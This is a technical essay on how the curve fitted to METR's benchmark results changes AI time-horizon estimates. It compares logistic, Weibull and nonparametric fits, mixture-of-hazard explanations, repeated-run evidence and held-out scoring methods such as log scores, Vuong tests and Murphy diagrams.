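Alexander Barry compared a much larger set of curves in METR's March 2026 note. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon depended most on the choice of formula. His eleven alternatives to the standard fit fall into four groups:

- Three keep the logistic curve but change the model around it. One gives all AI systems the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that some failures remain likely even on trivial tasks. The third adds to this ceiling an allowance for correlation between repeated runs on the same task.
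- Two replace the logistic curve with a Weibull curve or with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% very slowly as tasks get shorter.
- Two fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by minimising squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood.
- Four have no fixed formula, including isotonic regression and a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

The reasonable fits for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. For recent systems generally, alternatives to the standard curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry did not spend much time on each alternative and warned that some might contain mistakes.

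This spread between curves is small compared with the sampling uncertainty. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than the choice of curve. But his comparison covers only the 50% and 80% horizons, where the results constrain every curve, so it doesn't show that the curves agree on the 99% horizon.

He also did not include an exponential curve, which would have fitted Opus 4.6 badly. An exponential curve puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but on the standard fit Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

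### Why failures on easy tasks matter so much

Barry's edited results showed that a few failures on short tasks lengthened Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon. The standard curve is this sensitive because it has a thin tail, meaning its predicted failure rate becomes tiny on very short tasks. The next table compares four curves with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the same steepness at that point, though the ceiling shifts the second curve very slightly.

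| Curve | Predicted chance of failing a one-minute task | Loss of log-likelihood from one such failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, b = 1 | 0.14% | 6.6 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 0.64% | 5.1 |
| Weibull, k = 0.72 | 0.60% | 5.1 |
| Cauchy | 6.1% | 2.8 |

By comparison, a failure on a 12-hour task lowers the logistic curve's log-likelihood by 0.7, so one failure at one minute lowers it as much as nine or ten failures at 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, the predicted failure rate at one minute rises to 1.9%, and a failure on a one-minute task lowers the log-likelihood by only 4.0.

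Squared error limits the effect, because one failure adds at most 1 to the loss, however high the predicted chance of success. A thicker tail also protects the 50% horizon from a few odd failures, but it doesn't necessarily give a believable account of very easy tasks. The Cauchy curve in the table doesn't reach 99% until tasks are shorter than a trillionth of a second. The curve with a 99.5% ceiling never reaches 99.9%, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

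Errors in the human times also contribute to the disagreement between curves. Barry's correction for these errors moved several of the estimates for Opus 4.6 closer together. The approximate uncorrected values can be calculated from the corrected horizons and percentage changes in METR's note.

| Curve | 50% horizon before correction | 50% horizon after correction | 80% horizon after correction |
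|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Logistic with a common slope | 8.4 hours | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes |

Before the correction, using a common slope changed the horizon far more than replacing the logistic curve with a Weibull curve. After the correction, the common-slope fit gives the longest of the four horizons, but it is only 15% above the shortest. Barry's correction is very uncertain, so this agreement doesn't establish that the horizon is about seven hours. It does suggest that the curves disagreed partly because they respond differently to errors in task length.

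### Curves with no fixed formula

Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. It finds the best-fitting curve that meets this condition. Where a longer task has a higher success rate than a shorter one, it averages the two rates.

In the running example, the observed rates already decline, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged at 80%, 50% and 20%. It gives the same 80% and 50% horizons as the standard curve. Its 99% horizon could be anywhere below 15 minutes, a range that includes the 3, 36 and 68 seconds from the other curves. The results therefore support the 80% and 50% horizons without assuming a formula, but the precise 99% values come almost entirely from the formulas.

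Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, applied isotonic regression to METR's results for 18 AI systems. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 3.7 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 4.8 hours, and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. For GPT-5, the 50% and 80% horizons were 1.8 and 1.1 hours, so success fell from 80% to 50% over a much smaller increase in task length than METR's usual factor of four to six. Gulyas also reports slightly better held-out scores for isotonic regression than for logistic curves.

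This flexibility requires more data. A logistic fit can use results at every task length to locate the 50% point, whereas isotonic regression relies mostly on tasks near it. The error of isotonic regression also shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work reliably for such curves, so Gulyas resamples smaller sets of results.

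Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show both the appeal and the risk of dropping the logistic formula. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the system passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The system failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the logistic curve below the 95% intervals for the two groups of shorter tasks. A curve free to drop sharply could have fitted all three groups. But the two-to-four-hour group had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so the sharp drop might have disappeared with a different set of tasks.

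## Telling a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks

Even if we knew a success curve exactly, we might not be able to tell what produces it. Ord interprets the Weibull fits to mean that an AI system that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. But the same curves can arise if the hazard rate is constant within each task and higher for some tasks than for others.

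### Constant hazard rates that average to the standard curve

Suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate λ, so the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt). Suppose also that λ follows an exponential distribution across tasks with mean 1/h, in which low rates are common and high rates are rare. To get the average success rate at length t, multiply the success rate for each λ by how common that λ is, and add up the results:

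p = ∫ h e^(−hλ) e^(−λt) dλ = h ∫ e^(−(h + t)λ) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

The integrals are over all λ ≥ 0. The result is exactly the standard curve with slope 1. With h = 60 minutes, it gives the success rates in the running example, although no single task in the mix follows that curve.

| Task | Half-life | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
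| Easy (lower hazard rate than 90% of tasks) | 6.6 hours | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| Median | 1 hour | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Hard (higher hazard rate than 90% of tasks) | 18 minutes | 56% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average over the whole mix | | 80% | 50% | 20% |

As tasks get longer, a larger share of the system's successes comes from the easy ones. The hazard rate calculated from the average curve therefore falls from 1.7% per minute at the start to 0.8% after an hour and 0.3% after four hours, even though the rate within each task is constant. Every task could therefore have a half-life, as Ord originally proposed, even if the average curve doesn't show one.

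By Bernstein's theorem, a success curve that starts at 100% is a mix of exponential curves if and only if it is completely monotone. A completely monotone curve is never negative, its first derivative is never positive, its second is never negative, and so on with alternating signs. Zhao uses the theorem to show that Weibull curves with a shape of at most 1 and logistic curves with a slope of at most 1 are such mixes.

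A mix of constant hazard rates can't produce a logistic curve with a slope above 1, because that curve's hazard rate rises at first, while the average hazard rate of the mix can only fall or stay level. A fitted logistic curve has a slope of at most 1 exactly when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported meet this condition, so a mix of constant hazard rates could account for their curves.

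A mix of easy and hard tasks can even hide a hazard rate that rises within each task. Zhao considers tasks that follow Weibull curves with the same shape k but different levels of hazard, with the same spread of difficulty at every length. Such a mix can produce a logistic curve with slope b if and only if k is at least b. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2) within each task.

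In the running example, b is 1, so this model allows a constant or rising hazard rate within each task but not a falling one, even though the curve's own hazard rate falls. On the standard curve with slope 1, halving the length of a very short task halves the chance of failure. If the hazard rate fell within each task, failures would be concentrated near the start, and halving the length would prevent fewer than half of them. Ruling out a falling rate assumes that the logistic formula holds at lengths far below 15 minutes, where the example has no runs.

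### How economists separated the two explanations

Economists studying unemployment faced the same problem. People who have been out of work for a year find jobs at a lower rate than people who have just lost theirs. Long unemployment may damage people's prospects, or those with the best prospects may find work first.

In 1982, Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder gave conditions under which data on one period of unemployment per person can separate these explanations. James Heckman and Burton Singer gave alternative conditions in 1984. Both results require an observed characteristic, such as education, that multiplies everyone's hazard rate by the same factor and is unrelated to the hidden differences between people.

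If a handicap doubled an AI system's hazard rate on every task in the running example, the two explanations would predict different drops in success. If all tasks of a given length were alike, success on one-hour tasks would fall from 50% to 25%, because doubling the hazard rate squares the chance of success. With the exponential mix, it would fall only to 33%, because the system would still pass most of the easy tasks.

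In practice, researchers also have to estimate the factor. They can do so from very short durations, before the cases most likely to fail have dropped out, but only if extreme cases are not too common. Elbers and Ridder therefore assumed that the hidden differences have a finite average, while Heckman and Singer restricted how common extreme values can be.

The assumption of a finite average matters for AI tests. In Zhao's model it forces k to equal b, so a logistic slope of 0.8 would imply a hazard rate that falls within tasks. Without it, k can also take any value above 0.8. The assumption is hard to defend for METR's tasks, because a task that a system can never do has, in effect, an infinite hazard rate. GPT-5 failed every run on many of the longer tasks, and it may have been unable to do some of them.

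Evaluators also rarely have a suitable characteristic. Switching to a weaker AI system changes the hazard rates, but probably not by the same factor on every task. In 1993, Bo Honoré showed that economists need no such restrictions on the hidden differences if they observe several periods of unemployment for each person. Repeated runs are the closest equivalent in AI testing, but they are less informative because two runs of the same task show only whether the system got through the same length twice, whereas a person's two periods of unemployment can last three weeks and twenty.

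### What repeated runs add

If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of passing it twice is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which equals the chance of passing once with the hazard rate doubled. Requiring a second pass can therefore replace the handicap, and the evaluator knows in advance that it doubles the hazard rate.

In the running example, the system passes half its runs on one-hour tasks. If every task has the same 50% success rate, eight runs of one task all pass or all fail with probability 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. Under the exponential mix, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The probability of eight passes then averages 1/9 across tasks, as does the probability of eight failures, so the runs all pass or all fail on 22% of tasks.

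The table adds two further accounts. All four produce exactly the same success curve.

| Account | Two runs of a one-hour task both pass | Eight runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one length are alike, and the hazard rate falls within each | 25% | 0.8% |
| The hazard rate is constant within each task, with an exponential mix | 33% | 22% |
| The hazard rate rises within each task (k = 2), with a wider mix | 41% | 57% |
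| The system always passes some tasks and always fails the others | 50% | 100% |

In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that only about 60% would do so if the runs were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard. The calculated figure is as high as 60% because many sets pair a strong system with a short task or a weak system with a long one. Six independent runs all agree 74% of the time if the success rate is 95%, but only 3% of the time if it is 50%.

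This excess agreement is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the same AI system. Another possible cause is that runs launched together were affected by the same problem, such as a server fault. Zhao checked for this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation within batches was close to zero in both versions of METR's data. However, the check is weak, because in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

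Variation between tasks rules out the first account in the table, but not a falling hazard rate in general, because tasks can differ in difficulty and also become less hazardous as they go on. Pass-or-fail results don't show when a run went wrong. If a system passes a one-hour task half the time, its failures may all start in the first minute, all start in the last minute, or be spread evenly over the hour. In each case, a thousand more runs would still give a success rate of about half.

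### Zhao's test on METR's runs

An analyst can learn about the hazard rate within tasks only by comparing tasks of different lengths. Zhao does this by assuming that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Under these assumptions, the rate at which a system passes the same task twice gives a simple test.

If the hazard rate is constant, the human time at which a system has a 50% chance of passing twice is half its ordinary 50% horizon. In general, it is the ordinary horizon divided by 2^(1/k), which is less than half the horizon if the hazard rate falls within tasks and more than half if it rises.

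Using only pairs of runs from different batches, Zhao estimates that GPT-5's two-pass horizon on METR's original task suite is 81% of its ordinary horizon, with a 95% interval from 69% to 92%. The same method pointed to rising hazard rates for all five of the strongest systems in that data set. No interval in the main analyses of either version of the data was entirely in the range that indicates a falling rate.

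Zhao also cites a similar calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for passing four times in a row was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

The evidence is weaker in the larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Nine of the ten strongest systems have intervals on the rising side when Zhao uses all pairs of runs, but only three of the five systems with enough pairs from different batches do. When Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing, none of the ten systems has an interval on the rising side. Smaller samples may explain part of the drop, but the result still depends on how METR obtained the human times.

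Errors in those times can bias the test in either direction, depending on their form. Ordinary random errors around the true times make a rising hazard rate harder to detect. Correlated runs make a false finding of a rising rate more likely, because agreement between runs looks like variation between tasks. Zhao discloses that AI assistants carried out much of the derivation and wrote the code. The main propositions are short enough to check by hand, unlike the reanalysis.

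Even if the statistical results are correct, they have two possible explanations. Errors may build up during a task, so that the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, or longer tasks may be harder from the start, with difficulty for AI systems growing faster than the time humans need. METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. The results still undermine the earlier reading of the Weibull fits, since neither the success curves nor the repeated runs provide good evidence that AI systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

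### Experiments that record each step

Researchers can see how failure develops by scoring every step of a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, a system received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

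All but the two smallest systems were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept it above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the system added the new number properly, including to a wrong total.

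To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the systems' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the systems were at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Because they controlled how many errors appeared, the result can't be explained by errors being more common in harder runs.

Self-conditioning affects a run only after its first mistake, because until then there are no errors to imitate. It therefore doesn't by itself make the hazard rate rise, and it disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. A test for a rising hazard rate should compare accuracy at turn 1 with accuracy at turn 100 after a fully correct history. Smaller systems became less accurate under those conditions, so their hazard rate rose. Very large systems such as DeepSeek-V3 remained nearly perfect,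 which leaves little room for a rise over 100 turns.

Other experiments with repetitive tasks also find rising failure rates. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), leading systems repeated one operation many times, such as replacing letters according to a rule. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially with the number of repetitions, and for every system and task the results were inconsistent with independent errors at each step. A mix of easy and hard cases with constant hazard rates can't explain that decline, because it would make accuracy fall more slowly than exponentially. But each length was a separate exercise, so systems may have made errors at a higher rate throughout the longer exercises instead of getting worse along the way.

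*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates errors in recognising records seen earlier from errors in processing the current record and in keeping a count. Over long runs, recognition errors increased, while processing stayed stable and the count had no errors. Much of the increase came from records that had last appeared long before, and recognition did not get worse when that distance was held constant. The hazard rate rose because the work demanded longer recall, so a task that never requires longer recall might show no such rise.

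*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to METR's tasks. It covers 2,518 runs on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, and people marked the first mistake in each run. The software and computer-use runs also had labels for every step. In those runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

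A mix of easy and hard runs can also produce that ratio, so it doesn't establish that one mistake causes the next. Suppose 90% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step, the other 10% have a 50% chance, and errors within a run are independent. A step is then wrong about 4% of the time after a correct step and 43% after a wrong one, a ratio of about 12. Rahman and colleagues have other evidence that errors spread. An AI judge that read the full transcripts classed most invalid actions as consequences of earlier mistakes.

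*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that differences in task difficulty can mislead observational studies. With GPT-4, the coding agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that difference may arise because edits fail more often on harder tasks. The paper also finds that, in data used to predict which runs will fail, almost every comparison behind the reported accuracy is between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the predictors could barely distinguish successful from failing runs of the same task.

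Comparing tasks of different lengths has a similar weakness. *Beyond pass@1* reports that DeepSeek V3's rate of early failure rises from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones, and attributes the rise to errors persisting from step to step. The long tasks may instead have been harder from the start, which would violate the assumption in Zhao's test that long tasks are short tasks continued for longer.

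These experiments don't establish how the hazard rate changes within METR's tasks. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their exercise as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a system can choose among many actions and several plans may work. They also read existing records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning, but those records had no clean history for comparison.

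Recovery from mistakes also makes it harder to tell a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' data, AI systems solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and software agents recovered more readily because error messages and test results alerted them. The hazard of a first mistake can therefore differ greatly from the hazard of failing the task.

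*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the difference with a simple model. At each step, a run with no errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Since every run starts without errors, the hazard of final failure begins at zero. If the system never corrects its errors, the hazard climbs towards 3% per step. If it has a 20% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, the hazard levels off at about 0.5%. The hazard rises in both cases, although the system's chance of making an error never changes.

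## Comparing rivals on results they were not fitted to

Extra parameters let a curve follow the data it was fitted to more closely, including the random variation in those data. A fairer way to compare rival models is to test how well they predict results that were not used to fit them. A model's success on this test is its held-out score.

The analyst sets aside some of the results, fits each rival model to the rest, and scores each model's predictions of the results she set aside. For each of these results, she subtracts one model's score from the other's. She then estimates how much the sum of these differences could vary by chance.

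### What to set aside

The analyst should set aside results that are about as unfamiliar as the cases she cares about. To predict success on new kinds of task, she has to set aside whole task families.

Suppose a test includes a family of ten nearly identical two-hour tasks, and an AI system passes all ten but only half of the other two-hour tasks. If the analyst sets aside one of the ten, a flexible curve can predict perhaps a 90% chance of success on it and score well, because the curve was fitted to the other nine. If she sets aside the whole family, the same curve predicts about 50%, which is a fair guess for an unfamiliar two-hour task. Setting aside single runs is an even weaker test than setting aside single tasks, because repeated runs of one task usually agree.

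Most families set aside at random cover task lengths that the remaining families also cover, so this design hardly tests predictions for longer tasks. The analyst can test those predictions by setting aside the longest tasks, and predictions about new AI systems by setting aside whole systems.

### Four scores and their weaknesses

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If a model predicts an 80% chance of success, it scores 0.22 for a pass and 1.61 for a failure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so for the same prediction the scores are 0.04 and 0.64. Lower is better on both, and both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

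In the running example, suppose the analyst sets aside the 20 four-hour runs, of which the system passed 4, and fits four curves to the other 40 runs.

| Curve | Predicted success at 4 hours | Total log score | Brier score per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 20% | 10.0 | 0.160 |
| Straight line | 20% | 10.0 | 0.160 |
| Weibull | 12% | 10.6 | 0.167 |
| Exponential | 5% | 12.7 | 0.182 |

The two scores give the same order here, but they weight mistakes differently. Suppose one curve predicts 59% success where the true rate is 50%, and another predicts 99.9% where the true rate is 99%. These mistakes worsen the log score by similar amounts, 0.016 and 0.014 per run on average. The first worsens the Brier score a hundred times as much as the second, so the Brier score is a poor guide to which curve has the better 99% horizon. The log score has the opposite weakness, because a single failure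 on a very easy task worsens it greatly, even if a broken task or a scoring error caused the failure.

BIC, which penalises each parameter, requires no held-out results, but it is misleading when the runs are correlated. If a system's six runs on every task always agreed, counting them separately would multiply the apparent evidence by six but raise the penalty for each parameter by only 0.9. The exponential curve had a better BIC than the logistic on the 60 invented runs, but the logistic predicts the held-out runs better.

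The leave-one-out predictive density uses nearly all the data for every fit. The analyst removes one result, fits the model to the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability (or the probability density, for a continuous measurement) that the model gives to the removed result. She repeats this for every result and adds up the logarithms. In a Bayesian fit, the probability is an average over the posterior. The score is misleading when results closely related to the removed one remain in the data, as they do when a single run or a single task is removed from METR's suite.

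### How uncertain the difference is

The logistic curve's log score on the four-hour runs is 2.7 better than the exponential curve's. Each of the four passes adds 1.36 to the logistic curve's lead, and each of the 16 failures reduces it by 0.17. If the system had passed two runs instead of four, the exponential curve would have scored slightly better.

The standard error of the total is 2.8, which is the standard deviation of the 20 paired differences multiplied by √20. Pairing matters because some results are hard for any model to predict, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation.

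A difference of 2.7 with a standard error of 2.8 establishes neither that the logistic curve is better nor that the two are equal. The approximate 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 8.2, which includes both zero and differences large enough to count as strong evidence. At the same success rate and with the same two predictions, about 80 four-hour runs would be enough to exclude zero. To claim that two models predict equally well, an analyst needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter.

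Two models can have nearly equal scores and still give very different answers. On all 60 runs, the best Weibull curve fits almost as well as the logistic curve, but their 99% horizons differ fourfold.

The usual standard error is often too small, as Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*. Each result helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the paired differences aren't independent. Using theory and simulations, they find that the estimated uncertainty is unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model can account for, or when there are few observations.

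More data doesn't always solve the first problem. Sivula and colleagues analyse a regression model and a rival with one extra, useless parameter. The error in the estimated difference between the two models keeps a skewed distribution however large the data set grows. If the models also use the correct noise level, the researchers' formulas imply that the larger model still scores better about 16% of the time. They recommend checking each model against the data, and improving it if necessary, before using leave-one-out scores to compare them.

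### Nested and non-nested models

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. For example, the exponential curve is a special case of the Weibull curve. When the larger model has one extra parameter, the traditional likelihood ratio test uses the same cutoff of 1.92 as the profile likelihood, so the test doesn't reject the exponential curve on the 60 runs.

The logistic and exponential curves aren't nested, so that test doesn't apply to them. *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (Vuong, 1989) develops a method for such pairs. It tests whether two models are equally close to the process that produced the data, and neither has to be correct.

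*Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (Schneider, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in two steps. The first checks whether the models are distinguishable by testing whether the differences in their log-likelihoods vary from one observation to the next. If they don't, there is no basis for choosing between the models. The logistic curve and the straight line in the running example fail this step, since every difference is zero. Schneider and colleagues call such models overlapping, meaning they make the same predictions in some populations and different ones in others.

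The second step compares the average difference with its standard error, much like a paired t-test. For the logistic and exponential curves fitted to all 60 runs, the total difference is 1.3 and its standard error is 1.7, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Vuong's method also works for nested models and, unlike the traditional test, doesn't assume that the larger model is correct. In simulations with item response models, Schneider and colleagues found that Vuong's method usually did as well as the traditional test and sometimes better.

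However, the test uses the same results the models were fitted to, so a more flexible model still has an advantage. The test also treats observations as independent, so for METR's data each observation would have to be a task family instead of a run.

### Item response models across languages

A comparison of item response models shows how far in-sample fit and a held-out test can diverge. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested just over 100 open AI systems on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 maths problems in each of 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 multiple-choice questions in each of seven. They fitted three nested item response models to each of 53 slices of the data. Each MGSM slice is one language, and each MMLU slice is one subject area in one language.

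To the difficulty and discrimination of the two-parameter model, the three-parameter model adds g, the chance that even a very weak system answers correctly:

p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

| | One parameter | Two parameters | Three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, log score per response, in-sample | 0.426 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| MMLU, log score per response, in-sample | 0.180 | 0.127 | 0.124 |
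| MGSM, agreement with full ranking, held-out systems | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| MMLU, agreement with full ranking, held-out systems | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.691 |

The log scores in the first two rows are in-sample, meaning they measure fit to the responses used to estimate the parameters. The two-parameter model beat the one-parameter model on all 53 slices, as expected, since it includes the one-parameter model as a special case. The three-parameter model beat the two-parameter model on 43 slices and was marginally worse on the other ten. Dhar and colleagues attribute those ten results to the difficulty of identifying the guessing parameter.

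AIC's penalty for adding one parameter per question is roughly 0.01 per response on either benchmark. Adding a discrimination parameter improves the fit by several times that much, which is more than enough to justify it, but adding a guessing parameter improves the fit by at most 0.003. BIC's penalty is four or five times as large as AIC's, and on MGSM it would exceed even the improvement from discrimination.

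For the held-out test, Dhar and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of the AI systems and used it to select the most informative half of the questions. They then measured the correlation between the remaining systems' ranking on those questions and their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order. On MMLU, a random half of the questions gives a correlation of about 0.70. The three-parameter model's selection did no better than that, and the one-parameter model's selection did best. On MGSM, a random half already gives about 0.96, so the models hardly differ.

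This test measures how well each model selects questions. It doesn't show which model best predicts responses, so it doesn't contradict the in-sample scores, but it counts against interpreting discrimination as a fixed property of a question. When Dhar and colleagues divided the systems into two halves, the two-parameter model's discriminations for MGSM questions in the same language had an average correlation of 0.61 between the halves. The average correlation between languages was only 0.10. The discriminations are therefore more than noise, but they seem to depend on the wording in each language.

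### One slope for all AI systems

In METR's March 2026 note, Barry compared his alternative success curves by leaving out one task family at a time. For each AI system and family, he fitted a curve without that system's attempts at the family, used it to predict the system's success rates on that family, and scored the predictions with the log score and squared error. He combined the scores using METR's square-root weights.

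The logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems did best on both scores. Several others came close, including the Weibull curve, the standard logistic curve with or without the old penalty, the logistic curve with a reliability ceiling, and a locally fitted curve with no fixed formula. The held-out results are therefore a reason to prefer a shared slope, and with it the shorter 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but they give little basis for choosing between the logistic and Weibull curves.

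Barry got the shared slope by pulling each system's slope towards the average. Predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, so he went all the way to a single value. His explanation is that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit. The true slopes could still differ. If they typically differed from the average by 0.1 and each estimate was typically off by 0.2, using the average for every system would still give better predictions than using the separate estimates.

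Barry's test slightly favours the shared slope. As he describes it, he left out only one system's attempts at the family, so the other systems' attempts at it could still help to determine the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian removed each held-out family for all systems, and the shared-slope curve still beat METR's standard one on 11 of their 12 scores, so this advantage can't explain its lead.

### Letting difficulty bend with human time

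In all the fixed formulas in Barry's comparison, each doubling of human time adds the same amount to a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in two models, which they fitted to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their baseline was the shared-slope logistic curve.

Model 1 uses the flexible curve f introduced earlier, which converts human time into difficulty in the same way for every system. The curve is a spline, a series of smoothly joined polynomial pieces. Barry had also tried rising splines, but he fitted a separate one to each system, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why his did not beat the shared-slope curve. Fitting a common curve to the results of all 26 systems can reveal a bend that would be unclear from one system's results.

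Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value of f at the task's human time plus a random effect shared by the task's family and another for the task itself. The sizes of both effects can vary with human time. Another parameter allows repeated runs of the same task to be correlated. To calculate a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the possible difficulties of a new task from a new family, so the resulting horizons are marginal.

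They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group with models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions with the log score, the Brier score, and two elementary scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They computed each of these four scores with METR's weights, with equal weights per task, and with equal weights per family, which gave 12 results.

Both models beat the baseline on all 12 scores, but the scores come from the same runs, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. For most individual systems, the interval for the difference included zero, and the evidence comes from pooling the systems.

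The improvement comes largely from the nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. A logistic curve in log time has to keep falling through that range. Six systems of roughly the GPT-4 generation, including GPT-4o, had METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and their 50% horizons changed substantially. Some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the baseline and the two new models nearly coincide, so this analysis doesn't settle how long the horizon is for a system like Claude Opus 4.6.

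Horizons are hard to determine where difficulty rises little with human time, because a small change in ability moves them a long way. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units in total between 2 and 30 minutes. An ability gain of 0.2 units would then move the horizon from 2 minutes to 30, while elsewhere it would lengthen the horizon by 15%.

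### Murphy diagrams

An elementary score tests a model at one probability q. At q = 80%, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the model's 80% horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. Suppose a system passes 90% of tasks of some length. The average penalty per run is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if that length is inside the horizon and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is outside. If the system passes only 70%, the average penalties are 0.24 inside and 0.14 outside. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the model's horizon is the length at which the system's success rate is exactly 80%.

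A Murphy diagram plots this score for every q from 0 to 1, with one line for each model, and shows where one model predicts better than another. If one model's line is lower everywhere, that model has a better score under every proper scoring rule, because every proper score for pass-or-fail results is a weighted combination of elementary scores. The Brier score weights all values of q equally. The log score uses weights of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so it is much more sensitive to differences between models when q is near 0 or 1.

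In Nguyen and Fithian's diagram, the baseline does worse than the new models almost everywhere above q = 0.4. The new models' advantage is thus clearest at task lengths where a system has at least a moderate chance of success. Scores at a single q are noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged the elementary scores from 45% to 55% and from 75% to 85% to get their 12 results.

The diagram can distinguish two models at a given q only through runs on tasks whose lengths lie between the models' horizons. In the running example, the logistic and exponential curves fitted to all 60 runs have 99% horizons of 36 and 68 seconds. None of the runs are on tasks between those lengths, so the two curves have identical elementary scores at 99%.

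### What METR's horizons may be measuring

Model 2 estimates both an ability and a horizon for each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian converted the abilities into minutes by assuming that each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They chose that factor and the starting point to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The converted abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly more closely than Model 2's own horizons did.

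The R² is high partly because the horizons range from minutes or less to many hours, and any reasonable measure of ability would follow such a large change. The closer match with the abilities is more informative. A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes has little effect on an ability estimate, which depends on results across the whole suite, but it can greatly change a 50% horizon, which depends on where success crosses one half.

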